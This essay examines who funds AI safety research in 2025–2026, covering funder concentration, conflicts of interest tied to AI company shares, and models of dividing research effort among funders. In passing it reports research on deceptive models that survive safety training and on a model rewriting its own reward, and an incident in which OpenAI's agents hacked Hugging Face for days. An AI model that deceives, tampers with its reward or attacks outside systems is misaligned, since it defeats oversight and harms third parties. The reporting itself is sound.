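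The personal ties between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy are just as close. Amodei and Olah advised Open Philanthropy before they helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the foundation for years and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 while running Open Philanthropy's governance program. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, which could make them major donors to the organizations that evaluate their company.

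In early 2026, a critic in the effective altruism movement argued that these ties could lead to capture. On this view, a safety organization is captured once it depends so heavily on its funder that it could no longer publish findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if it has no such findings now. This could happen without any donor giving an order. Former colleagues with similar beliefs could all prefer research that Anthropic can use, and groups that want to stop AI development would get less money.

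The critic predicted that, if the concern is right, within five years money from Anthropic's shares will exceed 40 percent of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than others. Slower growth alone would not be convincing evidence for the concern, because donors might simply doubt that such groups will succeed.

Defenders reply that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and that some may support the company's critics. Governments and foundations with no stake in Anthropic have also begun funding the field. Open Philanthropy already favored practical experiments on machine learning in 2016 and 2017, several years before Anthropic existed, so a financial stake in the company can't explain how that preference began. A stake could still make the preference harder to give up.

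AI companies have published damaging findings, which is evidence against the strongest version of the charge. Anthropic researchers have shown that models trained to deceive people can remain deceptive after standard safety training, and that a model may try to rewrite the reward it receives. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware, and run networks of fake accounts for political influence. Such reports can frighten customers and encourage regulation. Delaney and colleagues add that research revealing a danger could make a company more likely to lose a lawsuit if it later failed to prevent the harm.

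A company can also gain from being candid about its models' flaws, because candor may attract safety researchers and persuade regulators to trust the company. The company still decides which flaws to publish. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge Anthropic's reports of misuse but argue that the company did not respond with enough research on protecting people after a model is released. They also found that several companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, possibly because Google DeepMind wanted to keep results from competitors.

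## Who pays for AI safety in 2026

Philanthropic funders expect to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest, but its share of the total seems to be falling because some other funders are growing faster. A growing part of the money comes from shares in AI companies.

### Budgets for 2025 and 2026

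An online digest from mid-2026, written for people who want to apply for grants or make them, lists eleven funders. These are its figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
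| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

The digest has only one rough figure each for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. The table uses each fund's figure for both years.

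Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025, less than the digest's figure of $400 million, which came from adding up published grants. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

Longview's figure for 2026 is a projection. The running total of AI grants on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the digest doubled that. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is mostly a guess, based on the $130 million the foundation had announced by June and its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The $100 million figure for Macroscopic comes from a job advertisement and may include giving to animal welfare and other causes. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million, and the table uses the midpoint.

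### Working out the index

To work out the Herfindahl index for 2025, start with Coefficient Giving's share, which was 400 ÷ 554, or 0.722. Its square is 0.521. Longview adds 0.012, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 0.004, Macroscopic 0.003, and all the others together about 0.001:

H (2025) = 0.521 + 0.012 + 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.001 ≈ 0.54

In 2026 Coefficient Giving's share falls to 1,000 ÷ 1,793, or 0.558, and its square to 0.311. Longview adds 0.038, the OpenAI Foundation 0.019, Macroscopic 0.003, and the others about 0.001:

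H (2026) = 0.311 + 0.038 + 0.019 + 0.003 + 0.001 ≈ 0.37

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from about 1.8 to 2.7. The 2026 index is about the same as that for basic AI research in the United States in 1988, although the 1988 figure counts all civilian agencies as one funder.

The fall depends heavily on the two weakest estimates. If Longview gave nothing in the second half of 2026, the index would be 0.42. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety, it would be 0.48. If both were true, it would be 0.56, slightly higher than in 2025.

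The index also doesn't measure the amount of money. Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave $154 million in 2025 and expect to give $793 million in 2026. If they do, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down would have about five times as much money to apply for elsewhere as in 2025, even though Coefficient Giving would still provide more than half the total.

### What the figures include

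These totals cover much more than research. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 included $157 million (45 percent) for technical safety research. The rest went to security and field-building, such as courses and career support. The digest's figures also include policy work. Most of the other funders don't separate research from other spending, so nobody can calculate a reliable index for technical research alone.

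The digest counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which began making small grants of its own in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a grant program that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The sums are small, so leaving out both BlueDot and Lightcone Commons raises the 2026 index only from 0.37 to 0.38.

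Donors missing from the data could matter much more. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, when Coefficient Giving itself committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building. The estimate may use a broader definition, or private donors may give a lot without publishing it. If unlisted donors gave another $200 million in 2025, all in small amounts, the index for that year would be 0.29 instead of 0.54.

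Including government and company money would also lower the index. If the 2026 list included Britain's AI Security Institute, at about $62 million a year, and the companies' safety staff, at the illustrative cost of $187 million, the index would be about 0.29, or 0.30 if OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation counted as one sponsor. Including the companies' spending on computing power could change it again, but they don't publish that figure.

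### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect what it calls its "growing multidonor orientation". In an appeal for more AI safety funders published a month earlier, it admitted that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money. It wrote that other donors could correct its blind spots, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some technical research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own grants.

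Coefficient Giving also wrote in the appeal that it could usually find outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. This is partly because Good Ventures leaves some good projects to others, and partly because many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group wants to take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The reasoning is sound for such groups, but Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors and had an incentive to estimate generously.

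Other donors have joined Good Ventures but so far have not replaced it. The money Coefficient Giving directed from these donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes, and rose from about 15 percent of its total to about a fifth. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. By the following spring it was advising dozens, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026). Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026.

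Most of the funding growth in the digest comes from funders that had been in the field for years. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large newcomer. ChatGPT and its successors made AI risk much more familiar, but that has not yet brought in many large donors with no earlier connection to the field.

Donors who follow the same advice also add less variety than donors who decide independently. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Tallinn's whole fund gives about $30 million a year.

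A commenter who has sometimes recommended grants for Tallinn's fund doubted that staffing was the problem, saying that at least five well-known organizations could each use another $10 million immediately. Muehlhauser answered that some groups with unfilled budgets were waiting for staff to review them, while others wanted different donors, and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". His answer is good evidence that researchers still had trouble finding independent funding in 2026, because he is a senior employee of the dominant funder and what he said makes that funder's position look worse.

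### Larger and faster grants

Coefficient Giving has changed how it chooses grants as well as how much it gives. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Four grants that it announced in September 2026 come to more than $300 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organization for rigorous alignment research |
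| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Expanding its research on AI control and related problems |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Benchmarks, data on AI progress, and the economics of AI |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to begin | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

The grant to Resolution, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving leads, is the foundation's largest ever for AI safety and is more than its total spending on technical safety research in 2025.

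Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, got approval 12 days after first talking to the foundation. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was far slower and more thorough, though the grant was much smaller. Together with Resolution, the new institute suggests that the foundation now wants more theoretical work than it did when most of its technical money went to benchmarks, though the institute does not necessarily mean a revival of agent foundations.

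Speed is useful if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which Coefficient Giving considers possible. But it leaves less time to notice mistakes, which are now more expensive. The foundation says it still turns down many good proposals.

Coefficient Giving is also starting more organizations itself. Muehlhauser describes staff identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and then recruiting a founder. His examples include technology for verifying international agreements and a credible scorecard of AI companies. His team closed a request for proposals to make time for this work. Through *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, Coefficient Giving also invites people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Under the old request for proposals, researchers chose which idea to submit. When the funder designs the project first, it has more influence over the topic, and it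 is easier to show that the money came before the research. This could be excellent coordination if staff identify the right gaps, but outsiders will find it harder to see which ideas staff overlooked.

### What the OpenAI Foundation will fund

According to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. The digest lists no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025. WTOP reported that the foundation gave $40.5 million to community nonprofits in December 2025 for purposes such as teaching people about AI.

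In March 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left research at the company to lead the foundation's new program on "AI resilience". The program is modeled on how older technologies were made safe. Cities, for example, made electricity safe with better generators, but also with insulated wires, building codes and independent testing laboratories. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba argues that solving the alignment problem is likewise only part of making AI safe.

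The program will begin with four subjects: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Under model safety, Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment science. The OpenAI Foundation also mentions industry standards and research on detecting problems early.

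This agenda overlaps with Coefficient Giving's, particularly on evaluations, so it may increase funding more than it broadens the research. It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, of which model safety would get about $33 million if the four subjects received equal shares. The same month, Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reported $250 million for research on AI's economic effects, and the foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences.

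Zaremba wrote in a June essay that the OpenAI Foundation would soon publish the resilience grants. In October the foundation's front page still showed that essay as the program's latest news. That month the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 community organizations to explore uses of AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the recipients may use any product or none, which is a sensible safeguard when the donor owns part of an AI company.

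### What the smaller funders add

The smaller funders cover subjects that the largest ones treat as minor. Macroscopic concentrates on preventing the misuse of AI, on the welfare of AI systems, and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on interactions between AI systems, so some of Macroscopic's money goes to a subject that companies have neglected. Longview has separate funds for digital minds and advanced AI.

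Tallinn's priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academics and made 27 AI safety grants in 2025. These four funders therefore make the field's topics more diverse than the index alone suggests, although Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and rarely answers unsolicited proposals.

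### Giving from Anthropic's wealth

Anthropic could become an even larger source of charitable money. On October 18, 2026, it announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. It went public a month later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the fund's shares are worth $75 billion. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one.

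Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Bradley Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety and interpretability research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. The company has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that many of the founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, which favors global health as well as AI safety. AI workers have also given $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals (Fore, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, 2026).

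Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Even a small share of that could transform AI safety research. Five percent would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the digest expect to give in 2026. But Berger's figure is a projection, and pledges by people whose wealth is in shares can shrink if the share price falls.

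### Why the new money may be less independent than it looks

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If a safety study reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper, more than five times the digest's estimate of the foundation's giving to AI safety in 2026. This could weaken outside scrutiny even without anyone suppressing the study, because the foundation and every other donor who held the shares would have less money to give the next year.

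Promising to give shares away, as Moskovitz has with his stake in Anthropic, reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A donor can also reduce it by selling shares and investing elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has its own investments in AI and biosecurity, and in October 2026 it committed future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*). When the profits pay for mosquito nets, the foundation has less reason to protect its AI investments for the sake of its AI grants.

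Redwood Research is an encouraging example of scrutiny that donors made possible. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. Redwood's funding comes mainly from Coefficient Giving, not OpenAI. Investigating Anthropic would be a harder test of donor-funded scrutiny, because Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, has invested in Anthropic.

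Counting donors separately could hide this shared dependence. Suppose 20 people with Anthropic shares each gave $100 million a year to AI safety, and everyone in the digest gave what they expect to give in 2026. If the 20 were counted separately, the index would be about 0.10. But if a fall in Anthropic's share price would make them all cut back together, it makes more sense to count them as one source, which would raise the index to 0.36. The second figure is more useful for judging the effect of a crash, but the first better reflects how many people are making decisions, since the donors might still choose very different research.

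Existing grantees have a milder version of the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization that planned to double its staff of 15 researchers. They are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. But the Center had relied on large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn and Schmidt had given to the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI is better protected than a group with one sponsor, but it has fewer independent sources of money than the list suggests.

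## Should one large funder or several decide?

Having several funders can protect an organization such as FAR.AI if one of them withdraws. Several funders will improve a field's choice of research only if they choose well and don't all make the same mistakes. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of problem with simple mathematical models, mostly to explain how scientists spread out across rival approaches when nobody tells them to.

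### Dividing researchers between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Because everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, every chemist uses them. But only model building could have solved this problem, so the whole community fails even though each member made a reasonable choice.

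To find a better division, Kitcher gives each approach a chance of success that depends on how many people work on it. In one version, the chance rises quickly at first and then levels off:

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, c is the ceiling that the chance approaches as n grows, and k measures how quickly extra researchers help.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. A might be experiments on existing language models and B a mathematical theory of how AI systems reason, though the numbers here are invented. If n researchers work on A and the rest on B, the chances of success are:

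A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20))

With everyone on A, the chance of success is about 0.60. But 60 researchers would already give A a chance of 0.57, so the last 40 add very little. If those 40 work on B instead, B has a chance of 0.26. As long as success on one approach doesn't depend on success on the other, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.68

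Kitcher simplifies the algebra by assuming that the two approaches can't both succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is then the sum of their individual chances, about 0.83. If the approaches are treated as independent, splitting has a smaller benefit but is still better.

Self-interest can produce a similar division without a funder. Kitcher supposes that every researcher wants a prize and that those on a successful approach are equally likely to win it. As more researchers join A, each one's chance of winning falls, until B offers a better chance. In the example, if each successful approach earns its own prize, researchers stop switching when 72 are on A and 28 are on B, and the chance of success is about 0.68.

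Michael Strevens took this further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else was a week behind. Strevens argues that this rule divides researchers among projects efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, compare it with a scheme that rewards each scientist for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example, that scheme would put 57 researchers on A. The priority rule would draw more people to A, the approach more likely to succeed, which makes sense if B is valuable mainly when A fails.

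But Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists know enough for either scheme to work. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When everyone could see what everyone else was doing, the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see only about half as far, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than a third as far, nobody chose the harder one. Disagreement about how hard the projects were also caused errors, though smaller ones. At the highest level of disagreement they tested, 7 percent of the scientists were on the wrong project, or nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty.

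These results favor having a funder with a broad view, because someone who reads hundreds of proposals can see more of the field than most researchers can. Prizes would also work poorly in AI safety. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer, but a method that seems to make an AI safe may only make it behave well in tests. Researchers also need salaries long before anyone awards a prize, so someone has to decide in advance how many people to pay for each approach.

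### What a funder's mistake costs

A single funder who knew the true chances could simply choose the best division. For 100 researchers and the functions above, the best number to put on A is:

n = 50 + 10 × ln(odds of A ÷ odds of B)

The odds, c/(1 − c), are 1.5 for A and about 0.43 for B. Under the formula, 63 researchers work on A and 37 on B. No number of funders could improve on this split.

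Now suppose the funder is right about A but wrong about B. The true ceiling for B is still 0.3, and the funder divides the researchers according to its own estimate:

| Funder's estimate of B's ceiling | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | True chance of success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 32 | 68 | 0.630 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 0.674 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 63 | 37 | 0.682 |
| 0.1 | 76 | 24 | 0.673 |
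| 0.03 | 89 | 11 | 0.645 |
| 0.01 or less | 100 | 0 | 0.596 |

Moderate errors do little harm. A funder who thinks B is only a third as promising as it really is still gets within 0.01 of the best result. Dismissing B almost completely is a serious mistake, because the first few researchers on an approach contribute the most. By this standard, Open Philanthropy's decision to give MIRI a small first grant despite doubts about its research looks sensible.

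Several funders can help if each might dismiss B for its own reasons. Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of wrongly giving B nothing, and otherwise divides its researchers in the ideal proportions. The table shows what happens on average when equal funders share the 100 researchers:

| Funders | Chance that nobody works on B | Average chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 50% | 0.639 |
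| Two, with independent errors | 25% | 0.652 |
| Five, with independent errors | 3% | 0.660 |
| Five, all making the same error | 50% | 0.639 |

Two funders can do as well as the five if they watch each other. If one ignores B, the other can restore the ideal division by putting 37 of its 50 researchers there. This works only if the second funder trusts its own judgment enough to correct for the first.

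Five funders who always agree are no better than one. Five independent funders who each have a 50 percent chance of dismissing B do worse than one funder whose chance is less than about 26 percent. So dividing a good funder's budget among worse ones can reduce the field's chance of success, even though their errors are independent.

### Mistakes that prevent their own correction

Unlike the funders in that example, who choose once, real funders can learn from results, but only from research that somebody has paid for. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this problem with the history of research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of samples from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but it used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. The study convinced nearly everyone, and for more than 20 years few people seriously investigated whether bacteria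 cause ulcers. The two scientists who established that they do won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one very slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method looked better and learned from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group settled on the worse method more often than when each scientist had only two contacts. A run of unlucky results could lead the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the results that would have changed their minds.

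Independence can also last too long. When the simulated scientists in Zollman's model started with extremely strong opinions, well-connected groups did better, because many poorly connected groups never reached agreement. In later models, limiting communication had little benefit when one option was clearly better, because nearly every group found it anyway.

If a dominant funder stops paying for an approach because of one discouraging review, it also stops the research that might prove the review wrong. A second funder would help if it made its own assessment, but not if it read the same review and reached the same conclusion.

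### The argument for two Coefficient Givings

In a 2026 essay, an adviser to wealthy donors said they would rather have two Coefficient Givings of the current size in 2027 than one twice as big. The adviser compared today's situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer.

Comparing a dominant funder to a monopsonist, such as the only employer in a town, works better for influence than for wages. The employer can hold down wages because workers have nowhere else to go, but a foundation doesn't profit from underpaying researchers. Grantees with no alternative do have to care about the main funder's opinions. The adviser had been in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A critic who worked on AI policy had similarly described a habit of "checking in" with others before doing anything controversial.

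The essay proposes a good test of whether a field depends too much on one funder: whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if that funder left. A field with a dozen funders could still fail this test if most are too small to replace the largest. The test also applies to a particular subject within the field, which may have far fewer willing donors than the field as a whole.

The adviser also argued that one organization can't make every kind of grant well. A $100,000 grant to a new project needs a quick decision and some tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs a long investigation. There may also soon be more money than the existing grantmakers can handle. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion across all its causes, and GiveWell gave $418 million. If both doubled their giving in a year, together they would give about $2.8 billion, a small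 part of the $37 billion or more that the adviser thought AI fortunes might bring to charity.

The adviser disclosed in the essay that they ran an advisory business and a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money more widely. The essay's main historical example is also weak. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own foundation. He later moved away from that plan, but the adviser did not claim that concern about concentrated power was the main reason.

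### Replies to the single-buyer argument

The essay acknowledged several objections. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them away from the old one. The field would then pay for two sets of managers, lawyers and accountants without gaining many people able to judge research. New funders would probably also make worse grants at first. The scarcity of grantmakers is a serious problem in AI safety, where it has already held back spending.

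A foundation that hires from the same small community as other funders may also share their opinions, like the five funders in the table who all make the same error. The adviser answered that talented people exist outside effective altruism and pointed to about 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs. Many could probably evaluate a malaria program, but far fewer could judge an interpretability proposal, so AI safety funders would have to recruit elsewhere, perhaps among university scientists.

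Some research needs a large commitment from the start. Kitcher has a second formula for approaches that make little progress until enough people join. If B needs 40 researchers to reach its highest possible chance of success, 0.3, then 10 researchers would give it a chance of less than 0.05. A small funder who can afford only 10 would have little reason to begin unless others promised to join. Kitcher suggests that some local autocracy can help, since a laboratory director can move a whole group at once. A large foundation can do the same, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Resolution. But this is mainly an objection to having many small funders, since two foundations the size of Coefficient Giving could each make such a grant.

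Independent funders can rescue neglected approaches, but they also give harmful projects more chances to get money. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is the most difficult objection to having several funders. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project. The chance that at least one supports it is 19 percent with two independent funders and 79 percent with 15. Cotra tried to avoid this problem by surveying others before paying for benchmarks.

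The adviser expected fewer than 15 new funders of comparable size and thought they could consult each other before making risky grants. According to the essay, a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Both points are reasonable, but funders that consult each other closely may also come to share blind spots.

How much the curse matters depends on the research. If a theory of idealized agents turns out to be useless, the field loses some salaries and time, so it makes sense to let one enthusiastic funder try. Work that might help companies build more powerful AI could harm people who never agreed to the risk, so a funder should be more willing to accept another funder's objection to it. The AI policy critic, who thought Open Philanthropy had blocked too many efforts to warn officials about AI, conceded that some of its gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

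Coefficient Giving accepts much of the case for more funders. In 2025, it appealed for donors who could correct its blind spots. It has sometimes offered to match outside donations so that it can help grantees who want most of their money to come from other sources.

It gave another reason for having several funders, which is that in policy work the source of the money affects how people receive the advice. Conservative groups benefit from having recognizably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. A single funder can't provide this variety, however well it chooses what to fund, and neither could a second Coefficient Giving with the same kind of donor.

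### Combining several people's judgments

A single donor can also try to get some of the benefits of several funders by sharing decisions among a group. Tallinn does this through the S-process ("simulation process"). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round in which 12 people evaluated applications.

Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how that value falls as the applicant gets more money. The evaluators then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each evaluator direct more of his money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money among the evaluators and their choices, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

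A simplified example shows why this differs from taking an average. Suppose two evaluators score three projects, each of which could use $1 million, and the donor has $2 million:

| Project | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the donor follows the averages, Y gets $1 million and the other two share the rest. If each evaluator controls $1 million, X and Z get everything. The S-process is closer to the second method. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes. This helps unusual projects get funded, but a project with broad support can miss out.

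The 2024 round divided the evaluators into a main group of six and two groups of three, the Fairness and Freedom tracks. Of the 80 organizations listed, only three got money from all three groups. The Fairness track recommended about $2.26 million, 93 percent of it for nine organizations that neither of the other groups supported. Some of the difference was intentional, since two of the groups were specialized, but the results still show that the choice of evaluators can change which work gets funded even when one person pays for all of it.

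The fund also included an imaginary evaluator who averaged everyone's opinions, but it directed only 9 percent of the recommended money. An evaluator who thinks a grant is a bad idea can publicly disown it but can't necessarily stop it. Two evaluators disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which was still recommended for $119,000. The S-process therefore protects well against neglecting a promising project, but much less well against supporting a harmful one.

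Regranting separates the decisions further, because each person can spend a budget without waiting for the others. FTX's regrantors worked this way, and Tallinn's fund has a similar program called Speculation Grants for applicants who need money quickly. In the 2024 round, this program had already awarded $480,000 to one laboratory at the Australian National University. The evaluators later recommended only $32,000, but the larger award stood. The difference suggests that the two decisions were fairly independent, though it doesn't show who was right.

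A regranting program can weaken its regrantors' independence through the way it pays them. The main benefit of having regrantors at FTX was that they might disagree with its staff. But they could earn more if the staff later supported projects they had funded, which gave them a reason to predict what the staff would like.

Neither regranting nor the S-process diversifies the source of the money. Tallinn can overrule the evaluators, and a fall in his fortune would affect all of them at once, much as FTX's bankruptcy ended its regranting.

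### Matching and shared grants

Matching is meant to bring in other people's money. If a large funder adds a dollar for every dollar a group raises elsewhere, the group receives two dollars for each dollar an outside donor gives. This gives smaller donors some influence over the large funder's budget, although the large funder still decides which groups to match. Tallinn's fund also has a matching program, which continues this year according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

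A match does less for a group that already depends on one funder. Suppose Coefficient Giving supplies a group's entire $1 million budget. If the group raises $200,000 elsewhere and Coefficient Giving matches it, the budget grows to $1.4 million, but Coefficient Giving still provides 86 percent. The group would be much less dependent if it set a firm limit and took no more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving. But with only $200,000 from other donors, it would have to shrink its budget to $400,000. Such limits are practical only when groups can find enough other donors.

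Lightcone Commons adapts the S-process for several donors at once. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written by one of its evaluators, explains that donors can choose whose evaluations to follow, bring in their own evaluators, or pick organizations directly. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can take part.

The program's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, sets out a rule that donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $500,000 project, a donor giving away $9 million would pay $450,000, and one giving away $1 million would pay $50,000. This prevents them from accidentally funding the project twice and gives neither a reason to wait for the other to pay.

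Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, so someone who directs $1 million earns $20,000. The fee could attract people from outside the existing foundations, which would help with the shortage of grantmakers. But it also rewards evaluators for attracting donors, and the easiest way to do that may be to recommend what donors already like.
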